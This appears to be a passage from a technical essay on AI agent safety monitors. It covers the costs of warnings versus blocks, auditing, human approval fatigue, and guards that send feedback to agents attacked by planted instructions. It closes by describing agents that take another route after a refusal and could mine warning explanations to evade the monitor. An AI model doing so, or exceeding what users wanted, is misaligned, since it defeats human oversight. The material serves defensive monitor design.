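The hedging monitor scores higher because a warning loses only 0.1 points, while a needless block loses a full point, as much as a miss. But its total cost is higher with either reviewer. With a perfect reviewer, its two extra misses cost as much as the sharper monitor's 20 needless blocks, so the whole difference comes from its 102 extra reviews. The less reliable reviewer lets through 12 of the 40 harmful actions the hedging monitor escalates, which adds 1,200 to its cost.

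Comparing each monitor with a version that blocks the actions it would warn about shows whether its warnings are useful. With the less reliable reviewer, the sharper monitor's warnings save 49, while the hedging monitor's add 313, so the hedging monitor's operator would do better to block those actions. The harm rates support the same conclusion. Escalating to this reviewer is worthwhile when between 1.4% and 22.5% of warnings concern harmful actions. The sharper monitor's rate, about 20%, is within that range, and the hedging monitor's, 28%, is above it.

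Turning warnings into blocks isn't always the best two-way alternative, so a tester should also try turning them into allows. Here that would give a total loss of 1,300 for the sharper monitor and 4,500 for the hedging one. If the monitor reports p, the tester can find the two-way threshold with the lowest loss on validation data and then apply it to the test set.

Since costs are uncertain, the tester should also find the costs at which the monitors' ranking changes. With a perfect reviewer, F = 10 and r = 1, the hedging monitor has the lower cost if a miss costs less than 49. With the less reliable reviewer, it has the lower cost only if a miss costs less than about 8.4, which is below the cost of a needless block. An operator who is sure that a miss costs at least 50 can choose the sharper monitor without knowing the exact figure.

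### Risk at the same coverage

Research on abstention often reports selective risk, the error rate among the cases a model decides. In the invented example, the sharper monitor makes 23 errors in 959 firm verdicts, or 2.4%, and the hedging monitor makes five in 857, or 0.6%. By this measure the hedging monitor looks four times as reliable, partly because it leaves more of the difficult cases undecided.

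A risk–coverage curve makes the comparison fairer. As *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes it, the tester varies the confidence a model needs before it answers, and at each setting records the coverage (the share of cases it answers) and the risk. The tester can then compare two models at the same coverage, such as 80% or 90%. The area under the curve summarises all the settings in one number, and lower is better. The curve requires a confidence for each case, since a monitor that returns only verdicts gives just one point.

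Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, drew such curves for three guards, using a separate model to estimate whether each verdict was correct. That model sees the input and the guard's verdict, but not the guard's internal workings. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they held out each of 13 datasets in turn and trained the model on the others. Qwen3Guard-8B was right about 68% of the time. An operator who kept only the verdicts that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rated most likely to be correct could retain about 36% of the guard's verdicts at a 10% error rate, or 60% at 20%.

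These curves treat all errors alike. Qwen3Guard missed 46% of the harmful inputs in the experiment and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones, so an operator who worries about misses would want to know how many misses remain among the retained verdicts. In the invented example, the sharper monitor's 23 errors and the hedging monitor's five each add up to a penalty of 500. Plotting the total penalty for firm errors against coverage would show that the two are equal, which the ordinary error rate does not show.

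A risk–coverage curve also doesn't show what happens to the cases the monitor passes to a person. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates business agents that can accept their own result or escalate it, models the outcome of the human review and measures the reliability of the person and the agent together. The last two cost columns in the invented example do the same in a simple way.

### Auditing a monitor in use

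Once a monitor is running, the operator can count its verdicts but often can't check whether they were right. Privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading the traffic, and an allowed action may do damage that nobody notices. Faulkner and colleagues' method can help an operator choose which verdicts to examine, but the operator still has to examine them, because on unfamiliar datasets the method's estimate of the chance that a verdict was correct was off by at least 20 percentage points on average. The researchers advise against treating these estimates as the guard's accuracy in production.

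The warning rate is easy to track. Suppose a monitor normally warns about 4.1% of actions and judges 10,000 a day. If the actions were independent, the daily number of warnings would usually fall between about 370 and 450, and a day with 500 would need an explanation. But actions from the same agent session tend to resemble each other, so the operator should set the limits from past days' figures rather than from this calculation.

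A change in the warning rate can come from the monitor or from the actions it reviews. To tell which, the operator can keep a fixed set of labelled actions and run the monitor on it regularly. If the verdicts on that set change after a model update, the monitor has changed. If they stay the same while live warnings double, the agents are probably doing something different.

Medical laboratories track uncertain results in a similar way. *Cervical screening under wartime* gives the yearly share of each result at a Ukrainian laboratory from 2021 to 2025. The share of "atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance", a middle category, varied between 3.9% and 5.4% with no significant trend. The share of high-grade lesions showed a significant downward trend, from 0.62% to 0.31%, which an operator who watched only the middle category would have missed.

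The laboratory's figures also show that a trend test can miss a sudden jump. The middle category rose from 4.12% in 2023 to 5.38% in 2024. With more than 180,000 tests in each year, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the rate fell back in 2025, and the five-year trend test didn't detect the rise. A monitor's operator should compare each period with the one before as well as looking for a trend.

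The operator also needs to audit a random sample of allowed actions, because a steady warning rate doesn't show that they are safe. An auditor can rerun an action in an isolated copy of the system or look for damage afterwards. If 300 sampled actions all turn out harmless, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of allowed actions are harmful. When no harm is found, the upper limit on the harmful rate at that confidence is about three divided by the number of actions checked. In the earlier example, asking about a published password became worthwhile at 0.017%. Showing that the harmful rate is below that would take about 18,000 checks with no harm found.

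Requiring a sample with no harmful actions can also fail a good monitor. In the invented example, 0.33% of the actions that the sharper monitor allows are harmful, so a sample of 300 would contain at least one harmful action about 63% of the time. If the auditor instead checks 1,000 allowed actions and accepts up to four harmful ones, the confidence is still at least 95%, and the monitor passes about three-quarters of the time.

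The operator can make the sample more informative by choosing doubtful actions more often, as long as every allowed action has some chance of selection. Suppose the auditor checks one in ten of the actions that a second model considers doubtful and one in 1,000 of the rest. Each harmful action found in the first group counts as ten, and each one in the second group counts as 1,000. Without these weights, the audit would overestimate the harm rate. If the auditor checked only the doubtful actions, the audit would miss any harm that both models overlook.

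### Limits on uncertain results in thyroid cytology

Thyroid pathologists have tried limiting how often they use a middle category. They examine cells taken from a thyroid lump with a needle and classify each sample under the Bethesda System. One category, "atypia of undetermined significance", covers samples that are neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant. The 2009 edition gave a limit of 7% of samples, according to *Rate of malignancy for thyroid nodules with AUS/FLUS cytopathology*, and the 2017 edition raised it to 10%. *The Role of Cytology, Histology and Molecular Pathology in the Diagnostic Process* says the limit is meant to prevent overuse, because the category has often become a catch-all for unclear cases.

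Many laboratories still exceed the suggested limit. *Rate of malignancy for thyroid nodules with AUS/FLUS cytopathology* reports that a Canadian centre used the category for 18.1% of samples between 2014 and 2019. Two other Canadian series, from 2010 to 2013, had rates of 5.5% and 12.0%. *A Comprehensive Approach to the Thyroid Bethesda Category III (AUS)* gives a range of 1% to 20% in published work and 17.6% in its own department. The third edition of the Bethesda system still suggests a limit of 10%. These figures don't compare the same laboratories before and after a limit was introduced, so they can't show whether use would have been higher without one.

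*Thyroid cytology Bethesda category III (AUS/FLUS)* names disagreement between pathologists as a major reason why institutions use the category at different rates. It recommends that institutions set clearer internal criteria, use peer review and draw on their own outcome data.

The Bethesda System also gives an expected cancer rate for each category, which works like a warning range. For the undetermined category, the range was about 5% to 15% in 2009 and about 10% to 30% in 2017. The Canadian centre that put 18.1% of samples in this category estimated their cancer rate at 13.2% to 25.3%, within the 2017 range. A middle category can therefore have the expected harm rate and still be used far more often than the limit allows, so an operator should check both.

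The Canadian estimate is a range because many patients never have surgery, and without it the laboratory doesn't learn whether the lump was malignant. The centre found 24 cancers, which is 25.3% of the 95 lumps with surgical results or 13.2% of all 182 lumps. If the other 87 had all been malignant, the rate would have been 61%. A monitor's harm rate is uncertain for the same reason when nobody follows up some of its warnings, and the operator can also report it as a range.

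A limit on warnings also gives a developer a reason to turn some of them into firm verdicts. If those verdicts are mostly "allow", the warning rate falls while misses rise, and only an audit of the allowed actions would reveal the extra misses.

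## How people and agents respond to warnings

A warning prevents harm only if whoever receives it responds usefully. The cost calculations used a fixed error rate for the reviewer, but people respond differently depending on how often past warnings were right, how many they have already seen and what else they are doing. Most experiments on these effects are about alarms in control rooms and cockpits. Applying their results to monitors takes some inference, because an operator who gets an alarm has to act, while a reviewer who gets an escalation has to decide whether to let an agent act.

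### Compliance, reliance and the cry-wolf effect

Compliance means acting on an alarm as if the danger were real, and reliance means taking no action while the alarm is silent. A user who examines every command that a monitor warns about shows compliance, and one who stops reading the rest shows reliance. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) takes the distinction from Meyer, who expected false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. Some later experiments found that false alarms reduce both.

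After many false alarms, people respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called the cry-wolf effect. This effect depends on the share of alarms that are real, so it gets worse as harm gets rarer. In the worked example, a threshold of 0.2 flags 100 calls, 38 of them harmful. If harm were ten times rarer and the monitor flagged the same shares of harmful and harmless calls, about 5.5% of the flagged calls would be harmful.

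Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, measured how compliance changes with the share of alarms that are real. Fifty-six people ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies and decided whether to repair containers that an alarm had flagged as faulty. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were real, and participants could not check whether a given alarm was. When 70% or 90% were real, people acted on more than 90% of the alarms. At lower levels, they acted on roughly the share they believed to be real, which psychologists call probability matching.

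Probability matching is a poor strategy when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, as they were here. If 30% of alarms are real, ignoring them all is wrong 30% of the time, while acting on a random 30% of them is wrong 42% of the time. People's beliefs about the alarm's reliability predicted how often they acted on it, but their stated trust in it did not explain that link. To learn whether users heed a monitor's warnings, an operator should therefore measure what they do, not just ask whether they trust it.

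Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants, apparently including these 56. In three of them, people could check alarms against other data, which greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect. The reduction persisted when checking took more effort but varied with the workload from other tasks. The equivalent for a monitor is a warning that shows what a command would do, such as which files it would delete, so that the user can check it quickly.

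### Splitting alerts into warnings and firm alarms

A likelihood alarm sorts alerts by how probable the danger is. The simplest kind has three stages, often green for all clear, yellow for a warning and red for a firm alarm. These stages resemble a monitor's allow, warn and block, except that a person still has to act on a red alarm.

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared two-stage and three-stage alarms with participants who were also working on a second task. The two-stage alarm was right 43% of the time. The three-stage alarm split its alerts into firm alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and warnings, which were right 29%.

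With a two-stage alarm, people acted on about 70% of alerts. With a three-stage alarm, they acted on 99% of firm alarms and 31% of warnings, or 47% of all alerts. Although they ignored more alerts, most of the ones they ignored were probably false. They also trusted the three-stage system more and did better at both tasks.

A follow-up study, *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014), tested whether a fourth stage would help further. It assigned 44 students to alarms with two, three or four stages. Each alarm checked 100 containers, of which about 30 were faulty, and gave 68 alerts. The alarms detected faults equally well and differed only in how they divided the alerts. In the four-stage version, red alarms were right 88% of the time, amber warnings 50% and yellow warnings 18%.

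The table shows how many alerts people acted on. The other columns are estimates that assume people couldn't tell real alerts from false ones of the same colour, since they had no other information.

| Alarm | Alerts acted on | Flagged faults repaired | Flagged faults ignored | Needless repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 38 of 68 | 16 | 13 | 22 |
| Three stages | 28 of 68 | 17 | 12 | 11 |
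| Four stages | 29 of 68 | 20 | 9 | 9 |

Wrong decisions fell significantly with each added stage. Needless repairs fell significantly from two stages to three or four, but the differences in missed faults could have been due to chance. Adding stages made no difference to performance on the ordering task.

The participants lost two points for either kind of mistake, so it made sense to ignore a warning that was right 29% of the time. It would not make sense for an operator who loses 100 points for a miss and 10 for a needless intervention. At those rates, the estimated mistakes add up to a loss of about 1,500 points with two stages, 1,260 with three and 970 with four. Acting on all 68 alerts would have lost 390. A label that makes people ignore the less certain alerts can therefore save work but fail to prevent most of the avoidable harm.

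The students with the four-stage alarm acted on nearly all the red alerts and most of the amber ones, but on only one of 34 yellow ones. They may have reduced the four stages to two by treating yellow like green. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding a two-stage alarm with a higher threshold, which stays silent in doubtful cases. Only the four-stage and higher-threshold alarms helped people distinguish real faults from false ones better than the sensitive two-stage alarm did. People with the higher-threshold alarm also left the fewest faults unrepaired, even though it missed more faults than the other alarms did.

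The figures from the experiment with 44 students suggest how this can happen. A two-stage alarm set at the border between yellow and amber would give 34 alerts, 23 of them real. If people acted on 90% of the alerts, as they did in 2010 when 70% of alarms were real, they would repair about 21 faults, compared with the 16 or so they repaired with 68 alerts. A developer considering a warning verdict should therefore also test a two-way monitor that flags fewer actions.

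### Why a third level sometimes doesn't help

Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, found a clear benefit from adding a third alarm level. Sixty students controlled a simulated water system while watching alarms for two faults, one of which could mask the other by making its indicators misleading. When an alarm sounded, they chose whether to open the indicators and diagnose the fault. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.92 at recognising real alarms for the masking fault with three-level alarms, compared with 0.47 with two-level alarms. The two-level score was almost certain to be near chance, because half of those alarms were false and all of them looked alike. The diagnoses are a better test, and they also improved with the third level, from 0.92 to 0.97 for the masking fault and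 from 0.66 to 0.76 for the other.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, found no general benefit from alerts that reported three levels of danger instead of two. The middle level covered near hits and near misses. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, while they watched a display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. The alerts helped them with this second task.

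In the first experiment, the two-level alert made equal numbers of misses and false alarms. The third level didn't make pilots better at detecting conflicts, and their average tracking error was 282 with three levels and 265 with two. In the second experiment, the two-level alert gave four false alarms for each miss, and the third level made pilots less accurate at detecting conflicts when the tracking task was difficult.

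The published counts for each alert suggest one reason these studies differ. The table gives the share of alerts that were real.

| Experiment | Two-level alarm | Firm alarm with three levels | Middle level | Benefit from the third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragsdale and colleagues | 50% | 90% | 10% | Better recognition and diagnosis |
| Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk | 43% | 88% | 29% | Fewer needless repairs |
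| Wickens and Colcombe, first experiment | 78% | 81% | 48% | None overall |
| Wickens and Colcombe, second experiment | 72% | 71% | 50% | None overall |

The pilots' two-level alert was already right most of the time, so there was little cry-wolf effect to remove. Adding a middle level barely changed the firm alarm's reliability, and the middle warning gave the pilots little guidance because it was right half the time. The pilots could also see the aircraft, while the 44 students in the simulated chemical plant experiment had only the alarm.

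This may also explain why Wickens and Colcombe favour a lower threshold while Zirk and colleagues found advantages in a higher one. About 70% of the pilots' alerts were real, even after the alert system became more sensitive. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their advice to systems where most alerts are false, as is usual for a monitor looking for rare harm.

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey found that likelihood alarms lost their advantage over two-stage ones when checking an alert cost more. Changing the proportions of the different alert types did not affect performance in their experiments, so the number of warnings relative to firm alarms may matter less than how reliable each type is.

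Evidence is mixed on whether likelihood alarms help people under a heavy workload. In 1988 research that Wickens and Colcombe discuss, a likelihood alarm helped people respond to alerts when a tracking task was hard, but pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's own study did worse with one under similar pressure. Developers should therefore test warnings on users who are also doing their normal work.

A useful first check on a monitor is whether its blocks and warnings differ enough in how often they are right. TS-Guard's do, since about 40% of its blocks and 5% of its warnings are right when 1% of calls are unsafe. But users who examined warnings only as often as they are right would examine just one in 20.

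### How often people approve an agent's actions

An escalation pauses the action, so a user who wants the agent to continue can't ignore it but can approve the request without reading it, which is equivalent to ignoring an alarm. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

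Most prompts are about harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. It becomes a problem when many of the requests are dangerous. If users approved 97% of the 80 doubtful calls in the worked example, they would reject two or three and let through at least 17 of the 20 harmful ones.

To measure how much people miss, Anthropic arranged a study with 1,053 paid testers who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). In 800 cases only the classifier stopped the command, and in six only the person did.

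Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic used the study to support making auto mode the default. Fatigue explains only part of the misses, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

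At the operator's usual costs, these catch rates make escalation the best choice for only a narrow range of p, if any. If the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions and never rejects a harmless one, that range is about 0.059 to 0.097. If the reviewer catches 5%, escalation is never best, and the operator should allow actions with p below 0.09 and block the rest.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run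 `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, and product designers who treat it as permission to ask less could be mistaken about what users want. But fewer prompts don't always mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often and also interrupted the agent more often.

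Measured review times come from a different task, reviewing finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who repeatedly reviewed code changes submitted by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, though the agents' code may also have improved. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in a queue, so it doesn't show that people read the code more slowly or carefully.

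### Simulating a reviewer who gets tired

Turan built fatigue into a simulation to find out how many actions a monitor should escalate. It uses the 125 hand-labelled agent actions and the penalties described earlier:

| Right label | Actions | Penalty for allowing | Penalty for escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

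The actions are deliberately difficult and include 54 ambiguous ones, such as installing a software package, and 23 disguised or adversarial ones, such as an encoded command to delete files. Fixed rules rate the clear cases, and a language model rates the rest for risk from 0 to 100. The monitor allows actions rated below a threshold and escalates the others. It cannot block an action.

If the reviewer never tires, escalating almost everything gives the lowest penalty. Escalating all 125 actions adds 73 penalty points, fewer than allowing just two actions that should have been blocked. The monitor's ratings weren't good enough to pick out a large group of safe actions, so it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones to avoid allowing any that needed approval or blocking.

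Some of the monitor's apparent mistakes may be matters of opinion, because the three simulated reviewers mentioned earlier agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.52). They had different attitudes to risk, and the pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe while the cautious one called 45 safe. Their majority verdict matched Turan's labels 74% of the time.

The fatigue simulation gives the reviewer a capacity, C. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to that number of reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches 20%:

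reliability after ℓ reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, for example, a reviewer's reliability drops to 20% by the 65th review, so someone who reviewed all 125 actions would catch only a fifth of the dangerous ones among the last 60. The next table shows the share of dangerous actions that get through because either the monitor allowed them or the reviewer approved them. Dangerous actions are those labelled as needing approval or a block.

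| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating fewer actions improves safety in this model because every harmless action in the queue makes the reviewer less likely to catch a dangerous one later. But Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the finding that the best escalation rate is below 100% follows largely from that assumption. The best rates also apply only to this set, where two-thirds of the actions are dangerous. In ordinary traffic, where nearly all actions are harmless, escalating 64% would be excessive.

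The paid testers in Anthropic's study caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, which fits the direction of the curve. But even early in their sessions, they caught slightly less than the 20% of dangerous actions that Turan's exhausted reviewer catches. The figures aren't directly comparable because the testers were watching for something rare among routine prompts, but the testers' early results are a reason for operators not to assume that a fresh reviewer catches everything.

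*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared several policies for when to ask for approval, using a different assumed fatigue model. The best policy changed with the model's parameters. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were about the actions that mattered.

### Why the credit for a warning should fall

If reviewers get tired, the cost of a warning depends on how many others the monitor gives. Suppose the operator can block or escalate each of the 80 calls at p = 0.25. Blocking costs 7.5 per call on average and a review costs 1. As an invented example of fatigue, suppose the reviewer's average miss rate rises by half a percentage point with each call escalated that day, so it is 5% for ten calls and 40% for all 80.

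Escalating n calls then costs n × (1 + 0.125n), and the operator blocks the rest.

| Calls escalated | Reviewer's miss rate | Average cost per escalation | Cost added by the last one | Total for all 80 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 600 |
| 10 | 5% | 2.25 | 3.4 | 547.5 |
| 26 | 13% | 4.25 | 7.4 | 515.5 |
| 52 | 26% | 7.5 | 13.9 | 600 |
| 80 | 40% | 11 | 20.9 | 880 |

The best number of escalations is 26, because a 27th would add more to the total cost than a block, which costs 7.5. At 52, the average escalation costs as much as a block, so escalating saves nothing overall. An operator who looked only at averages would escalate about twice as many calls as they should.

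On the 0-to-1 reward scale used earlier, a review by a perfect reviewer earns a credit of 0.99. To reflect the cost each warning adds, the credit would need to fall to about 0.97 for the tenth warning, 0.93 for the 26th and 0.79 for the 80th. Blocking one of these calls earns 0.925 on average, so the monitor would warn about none of them if the credit were fixed below that. If the credit were fixed at 0.99, the monitor would warn about all 80 calls, raising the cost from 600 to 880.

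Warnings about unlikely harms become especially hard to justify as the reviewer's workload grows. With a perfect reviewer, escalating a call at p = 0.01 has an expected loss of 1, the same as allowing it. If the reviewer already has 26 of the calls at p = 0.25, one more request raises the miss rate for all of them and adds about 3.3 in expected harm. The review itself and the small chance of missing harm in the new call bring the total expected loss to about 4.4.

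Changing the credit changes the number of warnings, which changes how reliable the reviewer is, so a developer can't fix this by choosing a better credit in advance. The developer has to estimate the reviewer's miss rate at the expected number of warnings, set the score, count the warnings the monitor then gives, and adjust until the actual number matches the expected one. Because a monitor gives the same verdict to calls it can't tell apart, ordinary code may also have to limit how many of those calls reach the reviewer each day.

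### Returning warnings to the agent

A monitor can also send its warning to the agent, which doesn't get tired of prompts the way a person does. Mou and colleagues tested this with TS-Flow, a system that uses their guard TS-Guard to examine each tool call before it runs. If a call looks unsafe, TS-Flow adds the guard's analysis and rating to the agent's context so the agent can choose another action. They compared it with LlamaFirewall, which ends the task when it detects an attack. Both systems used TS-Guard to check the agent's actions.

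The table gives their results for an agent running on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, the test of planted instructions.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| End the task on detection | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| Return feedback to the agent | 1.2% | 42.8% |

The agent completed twice as many user tasks when the guard returned feedback as when detection ended the task, with almost the same protection. It also completed more than with no guard, probably because the feedback brought it back to the user's task after a planted instruction had diverted it. The gain was smaller with Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, which completed 42.7% of tasks with feedback, 36.5% when detection ended the task and 42.6% with no guard.

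LlamaFirewall also had a separate filter for incoming text, so some of its lost tasks may be due to that filter rather than to ending the task. On AgentHarm, where the user's own request is malicious, the GPT-4o agent refused slightly fewer requests with feedback (94.3%) than with LlamaFirewall (96.6%).

How useful feedback is depends on the guard that gives it. When Mou and colleagues replaced TS-Guard with ShieldAgent, attacks on the GPT-4o agent succeeded 1.4% of the time, but the agent completed only 24.9% of user tasks. In separate tests of the guards, ShieldAgent had flagged many harmless AgentDojo calls, and needless warnings can lead an agent away from the right action.

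The explanation given with a warning also matters. In another experiment, the agent received either TS-Guard's full output, including its analysis of the request and any attack, or only the safety rating. The figures without a guard match those for the Qwen2.5-14B agent in the main results.

| Feedback | Planted attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
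| None | 86.5% | 52.3% | 42.0% |
| Safety rating only | 26.0% | 52.5% | 79.5% |
| Full output | 7.0% | 58.1% | 95.5% |

The rating alone stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and the full output stopped about 92%. We can put these figures into the earlier cost formula for a warning that prevents only part of the harm. If a warning costs 0.1 to process, warning about a call with p = 0.25 costs about 7.6 with the rating alone and 2.1 with the full output, compared with 7.5 for blocking the call. An operator might as well block the call if the warning gives only a rating, but a warning that includes the explanation is much better than blocking. This assumes warnings would prevent the same share of harm in other kinds of cases, which an operator would need to test.

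*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang et al., 2026) applies the same idea to chatbots. Its guard, GuardAdvisor, labels a user's request as harmful or harmless and writes a short explanation. If the guard detects a problem, the system adds the explanation before the request and lets the chatbot answer. The guard also comments on harmless requests that contain confusing errors or that the chatbot might answer dishonestly, for instance by claiming abilities it doesn't have.

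GuardAdvisor correctly classified 95.1% of harmless requests and 86.0% of harmful ones, close to the best guards that only classify. In tests with GPT-4o mini as the chatbot, judges preferred the answers written with its advice to the original answers by 63% to 34% on requests with confusing errors and by 69% to 28% on the honesty cases. Advice could also make answers worse. When GPT-4o wrote the advice for the requests with errors, judges preferred the original answers 59% of the time.

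These comparisons cover harmless requests, so they don't show whether a chatbot will refuse a harmful request after receiving a warning about it. Huang and colleagues also say that advice reduces needless refusals, but they support this with two worked examples, a romantic writing request and a question about reproductive health. The added delay was small, with response times rising by about 3% if 1% of requests were harmful and by 8% to 10% if 10% were. The delay would be longer if many harmless requests also triggered advice, because the chatbot would have to answer those again too.

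Claude Code uses both warnings and blocks with feedback. When a web page or file appears to contain planted instructions, a separate check adds a warning to the agent's context but still lets the agent read it. When auto mode blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer way without working around the block. According to Anthropic, a false alarm then usually leads to just one retry. Auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees and missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

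This kind of feedback can remove the reason to ask a person. If an agent recovers so easily from a needless block that the block is only as bad as a review, then F equals r, and escalating is never better than blocking, even with a perfect reviewer. The operator can escalate only when the agent has no safe alternative or when only the user can decide.

It is harder to tell how much the warnings themselves add. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But with permission checks and the additional safeguards off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for the warnings to prevent.

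An agent can also respond to a refusal by trying another route to the same harmful result. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. An agent trying to get past the monitor could use a detailed explanation of the warning to work out what to change. The agents in the TS-Flow experiments were following planted instructions or malicious requests, but nobody had given them the goal of evading the guard. A developer can test for workarounds by counting how often an agent's next action after a warning would have the same effect as the one it abandoned.
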